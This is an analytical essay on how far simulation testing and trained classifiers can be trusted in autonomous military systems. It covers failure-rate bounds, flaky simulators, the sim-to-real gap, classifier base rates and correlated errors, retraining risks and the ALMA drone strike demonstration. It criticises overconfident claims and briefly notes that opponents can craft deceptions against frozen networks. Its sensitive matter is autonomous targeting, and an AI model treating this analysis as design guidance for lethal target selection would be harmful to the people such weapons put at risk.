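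The software's record was a reason not to carry over the old approval, even though doing so would have been quicker. Developers had planned three iterations of 30R08 but needed at least 13. During fiscal 2025, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. A simulator that matched the old software could have shown those functions still working.

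The program planned to have a first version of the updated simulator running by the end of 2025, after limited checks. Pilots could train in it, but testers could not use it for scored trials until validation and accreditation were complete.

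## What a passed simulation shows

A navy that has tested a patrol in its digital twin wants to conclude that the patrol will work at sea. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The engineers simulated enough different nights to show that the patrol rarely fails in the twin.
2. The twin gives the same verdict when they run the same night again.
3. Nights in the twin resemble nights at sea.
4. The way the navy picked the patrol did not inflate its score.
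5. Nobody at sea arranges the conditions to make the patrol fail.

More computing power helps with the first two and does little for the others.

### How many runs without a failure

Suppose the patrol fails on a share p of simulated nights, and the engineers draw n nights at random. The patrol passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

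(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Simulating 10,000 nights without a failure supports the claim that the patrol fails on at most three in 10,000 simulated nights. To support a claim of at most one in a million, the engineers would need about 3 million simulated nights without a failure. A single failure in the 10,000 nights would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

Three million runs would take a lot of computing time, but they are possible. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that scenarios in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, averaged about 13 minutes each. At that speed, the runs would take one computer 74 years or a thousand computers 27 days.

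But the runs have to be independent. Running a deterministic planner 10,000 times in a repeatable simulator with the same random seed gives only one observation. A less obvious mistake is to generate 10,000 nights from only 20 recorded weather patterns. If the patrol's failures depend on the weather pattern, the engineers have tested only 20 cases, and the bound on the failure rate is closer to 0.15 than to 0.0003.

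Fixed-rule software also has a failure rate in this sense, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate the reliability expected of life-critical systems. Engineers had traditionally required a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for about 114 years, to expect one failure.

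Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could save time by repairing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

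Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. At one decision a minute, the rate of the reconnaissance drone's planner, it is 1,900 years. A thousand computers could now do that work in about two years, so the argument is weaker than it was in 1993 for a simple planner tested on its own. But as Butler and Finelli point out, a person or a program also has to judge whether each answer was right. A test of the whole mission also has to simulate the sensors and the sea, which takes much longer than a table lookup.

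How low the failure rate must be depends on how often the software could fail. For the Patriot batteries of 2003, that may have been millions of times in a month.

### Simulators that change their verdict

A patrol that passes a simulated night may fail the same night when it is run again, though engineers usually assume it would pass. Fixed seeds and deterministic physics are supposed to make simulators repeat a run exactly, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that several common simulators do not. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the software.

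Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated randomly generated tests in five set-ups, using CARLA and another simulator, BeamNG. Between 1 and 74 per cent of the tests switched between pass and fail when repeated, depending on the set-up and the safety measure. In one scenario, a car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second. In another, the car drove normally on one run but on a later run left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a parking lot and crashed into a building. When the researchers ran every test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs.

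*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) found that 43.6 per cent of the scenarios in a standard CARLA benchmark were flaky. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. Each simulator ran a different driving program, so the gap may not come from the simulators alone. The researchers point to the video-game engine CARLA is built on as a plausible cause of its flakiness. Game engines run many tasks in parallel to draw pictures faster, which can cause timing races like those in a planner with written rules.

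A planner can therefore be strictly deterministic and still both pass and fail the same test, because the simulator gives it slightly different inputs each time. This matters less for estimating a failure rate than for testing a single case. In a large random sample, the simulator's variation is one more source of chance, although it may have no counterpart at sea. But suppose a patrol fails in 20 per cent of the runs of a particular night. Engineers need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If they then repair the software and the patrol passes once, they have learned very little about whether the repair worked, because the unrepaired software also passed four times in five.

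Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish this unintended variation from randomness that engineers add on purpose, such as a laser sensor that occasionally loses a point. Makers can probably remove most of the unintended variation if they accept slower or simpler simulations.

### When the sea differs from the simulation

The 0.0003 applies only to nights in the twin. To draw conclusions about nights at sea, the navy needs to know how much the two differ. One measure is the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability in the twin and its probability at sea. An event might be "fog on a falling tide", for example. The distance runs from 0, when every event is equally likely in both, to 1, when no kind of night occurs in both.

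"The patrol fails" is also an event, so its two probabilities can differ by at most d:

field failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

This holds only if the conditions include everything that affects the outcome. If the real battery drains faster than the simulated one, the conditions are different.

Suppose 75 per cent of nights in the twin are clear and 25 per cent are rainy, while at sea 70 per cent are clear, 25 per cent are rainy and 5 per cent are foggy. Nothing else differs, so d is 0.05. If the patrol always fails in fog and never otherwise, it will pass all 10,000 simulated nights but fail on one real night in twenty. The clean record shows only that the field failure rate is at most 0.0003 + 0.05 = 0.0503. Simulating 3 million nights instead of 10,000 would lower this bound to 0.050001.

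The bound describes the worst case, and the real failure rate may be far lower. If the missing 5 per cent of nights had only harmless drizzle, they would add no failures. But even if fog makes the patrol fail on only one in ten of those nights, it causes a failure rate of 0.005, about 17 times the figure from the simulation.

To show that d is as small as 0.0003, the navy would have to establish, among other things, that conditions missing from the twin occur on fewer than three nights in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 10,000 nights at sea without encountering any of them, or 27 years for a single boat. By then the navy would have measured the patrol's failure rate directly and would not need the twin to estimate it.

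The size of the gap depends on the simulator, and two good simulators can disagree widely. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested one pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene simple, with a car on a straight road and a pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, starting point and direction to find collisions and near misses. It produced 400 such scenarios in each simulator. A scenario counted as unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

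PreScan produced 229 unsafe scenarios, but only 78 of them were still unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, and in 106 the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. Of Pro-SiVIC's 236 unsafe scenarios, 212 were also unsafe in PreScan. The only diagnosis common to both simulators was that the system performed badly above 72 kilometres per hour. Their results would probably differ less often for ordinary driving, because the search deliberately collected borderline cases, in which a small difference in timing can change the verdict. Still, at least one simulator's result must be wrong for each of the 151 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan but safe in Pro-SiVIC.

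*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small-scale car on indoor tracks with its digital twin. One of the two driving systems tested used a fixed procedure to group points from a depth sensor into obstacles, then planned a path around them and steered along it. On the harder course, this system passed all eight runs in simulation but failed four of eight in the real car, twice by hitting an obstacle and twice by leaving the track.

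The researchers then bypassed the obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, measured by motion-capture cameras. The car passed every run, both on the track and in the twin. The planner had been sound, and the twin's idealised sensor data had hidden the errors in detection. Eight runs are a small sample. If the real and simulated cars had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as four to none would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. But the passes with true positions support the researchers' explanation. This system had no trained network, so the gap between simulation and reality also affects fixed-rule software, whose makers sometimes treat it as a problem for machine learning alone.

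The other system was a trained network that steered from camera images, and the twin wrongly predicted both failures and passes. On the harder course, the network failed all five simulated runs but none of the real ones. In a different room, it passed all three simulated runs but failed all three real ones. Given the same commands, the twin also turned more tightly than the car, with a radius 45 per cent too small on left turns and about 14 per cent too small on right turns. The researchers suspect that whoever calibrated the twin used right turns.

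*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of error false confidence and false alarms. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, about three quarters of which proposed ways to reduce it. Only 61 reported how well simulation matched reality in more than one of four areas: sensor data, the software's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and safety outcomes. A supplier may therefore have good evidence that its simulated images look real, but none about whether a system that passes in simulation would also pass in reality.

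### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A twin's errors do more damage when the navy uses the same twin to choose among many options. Suppose it has 100 patrols that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 0.60. The twin misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two thirds of the patrols score between 0.55 and 0.65. The highest of 100 such scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

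0.60 + 2.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.725

The navy will choose that patrol and expect it to succeed nearly three times in four, when it will succeed three times in five. The twin's average score of 0.60 is correct, but choosing the highest score favors patrols whose scores are too high. In this example the patrols are equally good, so an inflated score is the only reason one ranks first. A larger search makes the overestimate worse. With 10,000 equally good patrols, the top score would average about 0.79.

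The harbour patrols described earlier had a similar problem, but there the error came from testing each route on only 50 nights, and the engineers could correct it by simulating more nights. This would not correct an error in the twin's model. If the twin slightly underestimates the waves on one side of the harbour, patrols on that side will score too well however many nights the engineers simulate. The navy can find the true rate only from evidence that does not share the error, such as trials at sea.

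Real options usually differ in quality, so selecting among them is worthwhile even with an imperfect twin. If the patrols' true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top scorer will average about 0.78 in the twin and 0.69 at sea. That patrol is better than most, but only half of its lead over the average in the twin remains at sea.

Selection probably also explains part of what Borg and colleagues found. Their search kept scenarios that turned out badly in one simulator, so it favoured scenarios that looked worse than they were because of that simulator's peculiarities. Some were bound to look safer in a simulator with different peculiarities.

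This suggests using a second simulator as a check. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a car's lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to the failures on which they agreed. Together they predicted the software's failures on a digital twin better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the same reason for combining simulators, which is that a result shared by two is less likely to be a quirk of one. Because the 2023 study used a digital twin as its benchmark, it doesn't show how well the pair would predict a real car's failures. Two simulators can also agree because they leave out the same condition, such as fog, in which case a patrol that would fail in fog will pass in both.

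### From cars to weapons

The calculations above apply to weapons as well as cars, because they depend only on how engineers sample and select. The causes of disagreement also apply, since a military simulator needs models of sensors and motion and may run on the same kind of game engine. *SensoDat* (2024), which mainly concerns self-driving cars, mentions earlier findings that drones behaved differently in simulation than in reality, and that their behavior also varied between simulated runs.

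The percentages don't apply directly to military simulators. The 43.6 per cent comes from one driving program in one simulator, and nobody can infer from it how often verdicts would change in a naval simulator. A military simulator that has gone through years of accreditation may be much better than an open-source one. Some military settings, such as open water for a missile, are also simpler than a city street. But a car maker can record ordinary traffic every day, while a force in peacetime sees little of the conditions in which it would fight.

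The largest difference is that an opponent may study the system to find out how to make it fail, which other drivers seldom do to a car. The 3/n rule assumes that conditions are drawn at random, but an opponent chooses them deliberately. Suppose an intruder can enter the harbour by any of 10,000 combinations of route, speed and timing, and the patrol misses exactly one of them. If the twin draws combinations at random, the failure rate is 0.0001, and the patrol has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 simulated nights without a failure, even though an intruder who has discovered the missed combination will get in every time.

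The opponent has made d in the earlier bound almost as large as possible. The fatal combination had a probability of 0.0001 in the twin, and its probability at sea is now close to 1. Measuring past traffic would not have revealed this, because the intruder changed the pattern only after learning about the patrol.

An intruder can wait for a dark night but can't control when one comes, and has to discover the weakness, perhaps by risking several attempts. Engineers can therefore draw the weather and tides at random, estimate the failure rate separately for each tactic the intruder might use, and report the worst rate. Testing 50 tactics on 10,000 simulated nights each takes 500,000 runs, and these cover only the tactics that someone thought to list.

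The engineers can also have a search program or a trained opponent look for the tactic that works best against the patrol, much as Borg and colleagues' program looked for collisions. This is a better test than random sampling when someone is trying to beat the patrol, but the weaknesses it finds may exist only in the twin, as with the blind spot beside the breakwater. If it finds nothing, the engineers know that their search could not beat the patrol in the twin, but they still don't know how often the patrol would fail against a human intruder.

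### What simulation does well

Simulation is still useful, most of all for finding faults. A failure in the twin is often more useful than a pass, because engineers can open the log, see which rule caused it and decide whether the same thing could happen at sea. Finding many of the faults in written rules doesn't require accurate physics. A crude simulation that closed the reconnaissance drone's home field at random moments would soon have exposed the gap in its rules, even with the wind and the camera badly modelled.

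Simulation also lets engineers test situations that would be irresponsible to stage. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that road tests would need hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that an automated car causes no more deaths than human drivers, and that they expose other road users to the failures the testers are looking for. In a simulator, engineers can put a child in front of the car as often as they like. They can also simulate a crowded harbour, a failed radio or a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

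Field trials can then measure part of the gap. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) develops a method for calculating how far a model's prediction can be from a system's average behaviour, for each state and command. This margin holds with a stated probability, and more samples can tighten it. Engineers could use it to decide how much extra battery or sea room to leave the patrol boat. The margin would cover the boat's motion, which the navy can measure, but not the intruder's plans.

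Engineers can also mix real and simulated parts. In one set-up, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco drove the real car with its real sensors and inserted virtual obstacles into the sensor data. The fixed-procedure system had passed all eight fully simulated runs. In this set-up it failed four of eight, as it had on the real track, and hit obstacles at the same place. A navy could similarly send its boat out at night and add simulated intruders to the radar data. The test would include real waves and clutter without putting another vessel at risk.

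A few hundred real missions can give a tighter bound on the failure rate in the field than thousands of simulated ones. If the boat completes 300 nights at sea without a failure, in conditions typical of its later use, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.01 on its failure rate. That is about a fifth of the 0.0503 bound from 10,000 simulated nights with a distance of 0.05 between simulation and field. The twin is still useful because it can show the navy which kinds of night are most likely to cause trouble and so need the most trials.

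The navy can also narrow its claim. If it approves the patrol only for nights with at least two kilometres of visibility, the claim no longer covers foggy nights, and the remaining difference between the twin and the sea may be small enough for the simulation results to be useful evidence. The boat's planner then has to check the visibility before it chooses the patrol, and that check is only as reliable as the sensors and software that tell fog from a clear night.

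## When a trained classifier supplies the planner's facts

Suppose the navy lets a trained network judge visibility from the boat's camera. One foggy night the network returns "clear", and the planner selects a patrol that the officers approved only for clear nights. The planner has followed its rules, so engineers would find no error in its code.

The planner acts correctly if its facts are correct, but some of them come from a learned component that is sometimes wrong. What the makers have shown about the planner therefore holds for the whole system only when the learned component is right, and no one can tell how often that is by reading the planner's code.

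### A guarantee with a condition

Engineers can write this condition as a contract between components. *Pacti* (2023) presents software for working with such contracts. In one of its examples, engineers measure an object detector's rates of correct detection on a test set. If those rates lie within stated bounds, the engineers can conclude that the whole system will meet its requirement with the desired probability.

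The bounds come from a calculation like the one that Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out. Proofs about controllers, they observe, rely heavily on the assumption that the perceived world is "perfect". They replace that assumption with the classifier's measured error table, which engineers call a confusion matrix. Its entry C(i, j) is the share of objects truly of class j that the classifier labels as i. With fixed rules, each label leads to one known action, so

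P(action a, given true class j) = sum of C(i, j) over all labels i that lead to a

In the paper's example, a car must stop beside a pedestrian and must not stop if there is none. The classifier gives the car a new label at every step along the road, and chaining the label probabilities gives the probability that the car obeys both rules for the whole drive. A deterministic controller adds no randomness, so all the uncertainty in the result comes from the classifier.

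A cruder bound needs only the error rates. If a planner uses five learned facts and each is wrong 2 per cent of the time, then

P(wrong action) ≤ P(at least one wrong fact) ≤ 5 × 0.02 = 0.10

The true figure may be much lower, because many of the classifier's mistakes don't change what the planner does. A planner that ignores all fishing boats will do the same thing whether the classifier calls one a trawler or a crabber. But a good average score doesn't show that the remaining mistakes are harmless. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found that perception errors could make a self-driving planner fail even when the perception system scored well on standard measures.

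### Two false alarms for every real one

A classifier with good error rates can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a drone watches a road while 1,000 vehicles pass, of which 10 are military. Its classifier recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles (the detection rate) and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian ones for military (the false-positive rate). On average:

correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

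false alarms: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8

share of alarms that are correct: 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 0.32

Only about a third of the 29 alarms are correct, because there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one. The planner receives the same fact, "military vehicle", each time. If the other facts are also the same, a deterministic planner must choose the same course of action whether the vehicle is a school bus or a missile launcher.

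This problem does not show up in the classifier's overall accuracy. The classifier labels 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but a useless program that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 99 per cent.

The share of correct alarms depends on the traffic as well as on the classifier:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
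| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

A test set with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles corresponds to the bottom row. A maker who tests on such a set can truthfully report that 98 per cent of alarms were correct, and the buyer may fly the drone over a road like the one in the second row. To make nine in ten alarms correct on that road without missing more military vehicles, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

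### Thresholds and confidence scores

The patrol aircraft's planner treats a vessel as military if the classifier's score exceeds 0.9. Scores of 0.899 and 0.901 reflect almost the same evidence, but the aircraft stays on patrol at 0.899 and may request permission to attack at 0.901. A passing cloud could change the score by that much. If the score hovers around 0.9, the aircraft may also switch plans every time the planner runs. Engineers can stop this switching with two thresholds, so that the planner starts treating a vessel as military above 0.92 and stops only below 0.85. However, a tiny rise in the score past 0.92 can still change the plan.

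Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Suppose a higher threshold on the road lowers the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.2 per cent. The drone now raises 8 correct alarms and about 2 false ones, but misses an average of 2 military vehicles instead of 0.5. Badithela and colleagues note that designers of safety-critical systems usually try to minimize missed detections, and argue that this isn't always the best way to meet the specification. A car that often detects pedestrians who aren't there will keep stopping where it must not. A reconnaissance drone could reasonably use a low threshold for taking another photograph and a much higher one for anything that leads to an attack.

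*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) starts from the planner instead. Its method inserts hypothetical objects into a scene, one at a time, and finds those that would change the planner's action. A second detector then examines the parts of the image where those objects would appear. A deterministic planner helps here because the same hypothetical object always has the same effect.

Giving the planner the score itself, so that it can weigh a 0.91 differently from a 0.99, works only if the scores are calibrated. This means that about 91 per cent of the vehicles with a score of 0.91 are military. Training doesn't ensure calibration. For example, a network can give scores near 0.91 to 200 vehicles of which only 130 are military, when the score should have been 0.65.

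Even a calibrated score can become wrong when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. Military vehicles then get a score of 0.91 about ten times as often as civilian ones do. If the road carries 99 civilian vehicles for each military one, the odds that a vehicle with that score is military are about 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. Engineers who know the mix can correct the score, but a force at war often doesn't know it, and the opponent can change the mix by moving a convoy.

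### Second looks

An obvious remedy is to look more than once. If the classifier wrongly labels a civilian vehicle 2 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

A drone that required three alarms would then almost never act on a civilian vehicle. It would also miss more military vehicles, because the probability of detecting one all three times would be 0.95³, or about 86 per cent.

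But errors on the same vehicle are rarely independent. If a deterministic network misclassifies a picture, it will make the same error each time it processes that picture, and pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. A network that misclassifies a lorry with long pipes on its roof as a rocket launcher will probably do so again from the same side in the same light. In the extreme case, where one false alarm always means three, the chance of three false alarms stays at 0.02.

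Most real cases lie in between, but closer to the bad end than people might expect. Suppose the network always misclassifies 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and misclassifies the rest at random about 1 per cent of the time. The false-positive rate for a single look is again about 2 per cent. Three looks remove nearly all the random errors but none of the persistent ones, so the rate falls to 1 per cent, and even a hundred looks would not lower it further. The drone would still raise about ten false alarms on the road.

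*EMPERROR* (2024), which models the errors of detectors in self-driving cars, gives reasons to expect mistakes to persist. A detector's errors often depend on the scene, such as an object's position relative to the car, other objects near it or its place on the map, and these change little from one moment to the next. Badithela and colleagues' calculation treats errors at successive steps as independent, so it may be too optimistic about a vehicle that the car sees many times. Looking from another direction, or using radar as well as a camera, should help more than looking again from the same direction with the same sensor.

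Averaging has the same limit. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish company's account of its drone software, reports that combining successive estimates of an object's position made them considerably more accurate. That is plausible because random position errors in different directions partly cancel, but averaging cannot correct a wrong label that persists from picture to picture.

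### One model in every aircraft

Drones can look from different directions, which makes some of their errors independent. But if they all carry the same network, they share its weaknesses. *EMPERROR* notes that errors are specific to a detector's design and weights, so separately trained networks make partly different errors.

Suppose three drones vote on each vehicle and the majority decides. With independent errors of 2 per cent, at least two of the three mislabel a civilian vehicle with probability

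3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

If all three make the same mistakes, the figure is still 0.02, about 17 times higher. The commander sees a unanimous vote either way. Shared mistakes also happen at the same time. A force may be able to cope with one wrong report from each of fifty drones over a month more easily than with fifty wrong reports about one convoy in the same minute.

Networking can spread an error from one drone to another. Scaleout's drones share their detections with one another and with the ground station whenever a radio link is available. This helps a drone that has not yet seen a vehicle, but if it accepts a wrong label from another drone, it starts with a mistake it might not have made itself.

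### New places, weather and camouflage

All these calculations used fixed error rates. In practice, the rates change when the pictures differ from those in the training and test data, a difference known as distribution shift. Maven is a well-known military example. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the training data for its image recognition came at first from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the Americans tried to use it to monitor refugees in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion, it was of little use until they added satellite pictures of Ukraine.

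Newer research shows that the problem persists with current networks. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight kinds of publicly available detector on military footage that none of them could have seen in training. The footage came from two European sites and included snow, rain and vehicles partly hidden by trees. Drones filmed the 654 aerial frames in France. The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which is not the percentage of objects found but a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

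Before any further training, the best detector scored 18.7 out of 100 from the air and 29.7 from the ground. On objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, no detector exceeded 10 under a stricter rule for placing boxes. The task was also easier than the one a weapon would face, because the researchers merged all vehicles into one class and so didn't test whether a detector could tell a tank from a bus.

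These scores understate what a good military system could do. The detectors were trained on civilian pictures, and the researchers conclude that training on military footage remains crucial. Some low scores came from harmless disagreements about where to draw a box, such as whether to include a tank's gun barrel. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the gap between 18.7 and 29.7 may partly reflect the difference in location. The results are still strong evidence against installing a civilian detector in a military drone based on its civilian test scores.

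*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a classifier's accuracy can vary within one war. The researchers used a general-purpose network, which they had not trained for the task, to identify the type of vehicle in 289 pictures from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. The researchers link the differences to the quality of the videos, but don't state whether the cameras were on drones. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A buyer who had tested the network only on the first and third videos would have expected it to be right at least four times in five.

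Camouflage deliberately changes how a vehicle looks. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles of 15 types. On a measure like the one above, it scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. The camouflaged vehicles were mostly photographed close up from the ground and remained clearly visible, and the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. In pictures taken from a drone, the same vehicles would appear smaller and from above, so these scores don't transfer directly to detection from the air.

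Besides using ordinary camouflage, opponents can design deceptions for a particular classifier or tamper with its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that such attacks are possible wherever a network's outputs are a reproducible function of its inputs. A deception that works once on a frozen network will therefore work again whenever the network receives similar enough pictures.

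Engineers can compare incoming pictures with the training data and raise a warning when they differ, so the same group goes too far in claiming that neither the operator nor the system can flag a confident error of this kind in real time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies three tools for detecting such differences and measures how long each takes to reach a decision, a delay that earlier evaluations tended to overlook. On an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second, a tool that needed two minutes of pictures would raise its warning six kilometres after the terrain had changed.

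### Retraining

When a classifier does badly in a new place, engineers can retrain it with pictures from there. Retraining produces a different classifier, so the planner's approval, which depended on the old classifier's error rates, doesn't carry over. A maker might overlook this because the planner's code stays the same.

Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities and tested them again on the military footage. Every type of detector got better on footage shot from the air and worse on footage shot from the ground. The table gives the scores for four of them.

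| Detector | Air, before | Air, after | Ground, before | Ground, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (R101) | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| D-FINE (M) | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| YOLO-World (X) | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| YOLO11 (X) | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |

A team that tested only the aerial pictures it cared about would have reported a success. If ground vehicles also used the detector, their crews would have received a much worse version described as an improvement.

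Retraining doesn't always do such damage. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training pictures, which raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 and hardly changed its score on uncamouflaged ones. But for one of the three types of camouflage, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9. That drop may be due to chance, since each version had only three training runs, but an operator who mostly encounters that type of camouflage would want to know about it before the update.

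The rules around the classifier may also need to change. Engineers chose the patrol aircraft's threshold of 0.9 by studying the old network's scores. The new network might give 0.9 to vessels that the old one scored at 0.8, and the unchanged rule would then let through alarms that it used to block.

Scaleout's plans could raise this question often. The company acknowledges that a static model will perform worse in arctic conditions or against camouflage or new types of target. It therefore plans to retrain models on data from the field and send new versions to whole swarms "without manual intervention". According to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, sees a lasting advantage in releasing several new versions within a single day or operation. He also says that a model trained in the desert will work badly in a city, which is a good reason to update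 it. But by the 3/n rule, showing that a version misclassifies at most one civilian vehicle in a thousand requires testing it on 3,000 correctly labelled civilian vehicles without a mistake. Each new version needs that test again, with pictures from the place where it will fly, and somebody has to establish what those pictures show.

A contract reduces the work of checking a new classifier but doesn't eliminate it. If the planner's proof requires only that the classifier's errors stay within certain bounds, engineers can leave the planner unchanged and check each new version of the classifier against those bounds. They can automate much of this with a stored set of test pictures from both old and new conditions. A version that improves in fog but exceeds its permitted false-positive rate in sunshine would then fail before it was installed on a drone.

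### The ALMA demonstration

In January 2026, a small drone in Sweden used an onboard vision model to pick out a target and dropped an explosive on it. The drone came from ALMA, a programme led by BAE Systems Bofors, with AI from Scaleout, to build a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone detected several possible targets, calculated their positions, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and flew to it. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, and the drone needed no radio link.

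In the strike described in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), people had beforehand set the parameters under which the drone was to engage an armoured engineering vehicle and drawn the map it relied on. Somebody pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. The software decided which objects in view were targets, what type each was and which to attack first. If the parameters named only a type of vehicle, the drone selected the individual target itself, and a weapon that worked this way would be autonomous under the US definition.

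Scaleout's February 2026 article describes how such software can divide the work. A trained model detects and classifies objects, then a written formula ranks them by criteria that people can set for each mission, and the highest-ranked object becomes the target. The article covers a strike demonstration in arctic conditions, which Tom's Hardware treats as separate from the ALMA drone's flight, so the ALMA drone may have differed in its details. Scaleout writes that the detection step should be "fast, local, and deterministic", but a detector can be all three and still mislabel vehicles. The company reports that heavy fog challenged its detection models and gives no error rates for them.

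The ALMA flight shows that a cheap drone can carry out the whole sequence alone. It provides almost no information about how often the drone would be right. Applying the calculation behind the 3/n rule to a single success gives

(1 − p)¹ = 0.05, so p = 0.95

A single successful flight is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the evidence that it is lower has to come from other tests.

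Even the classifier from the road example would probably have passed a demonstration like this one. If the area held one military vehicle and ten civilian ones, and its errors were independent, it would label all eleven correctly with probability

0.95 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

On the road, two thirds of that classifier's alarms were false. A more informative trial would include many civilian vehicles, some chosen because they resemble the target, and would count how many times the drone picked a civilian vehicle.

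### Human observers and older sensors

Defenders of trained classifiers can reply that the alternatives make mistakes too. A classifier that makes mistakes could still save lives if it replaces something worse. The Vincennes crew reported a climbing airliner as descending, and an identification system with no learned component failed to protect the Tornado. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Army put its Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. Days later, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. Because the system was in automatic mode, that order was enough to start an engagement, and a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18. The officer either did not know the order could do this or forgot it under pressure.

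This is a good argument, but only measurements can show whether it applies to a given system. Suppose a human observer watching the same road recognises 80 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes 0.5 per cent of the civilian ones for military. The observer raises 8 correct alarms and about 5 false ones, against 9.5 and 19.8 for the classifier. The classifier is better for a commander who wants to miss nothing and will check every report, but the observer is much better for one who intends to fire on each alarm. If the observer mistook 3 per cent of the civilian vehicles instead, the observer would raise fewer correct alarms and more false ones than the classifier.

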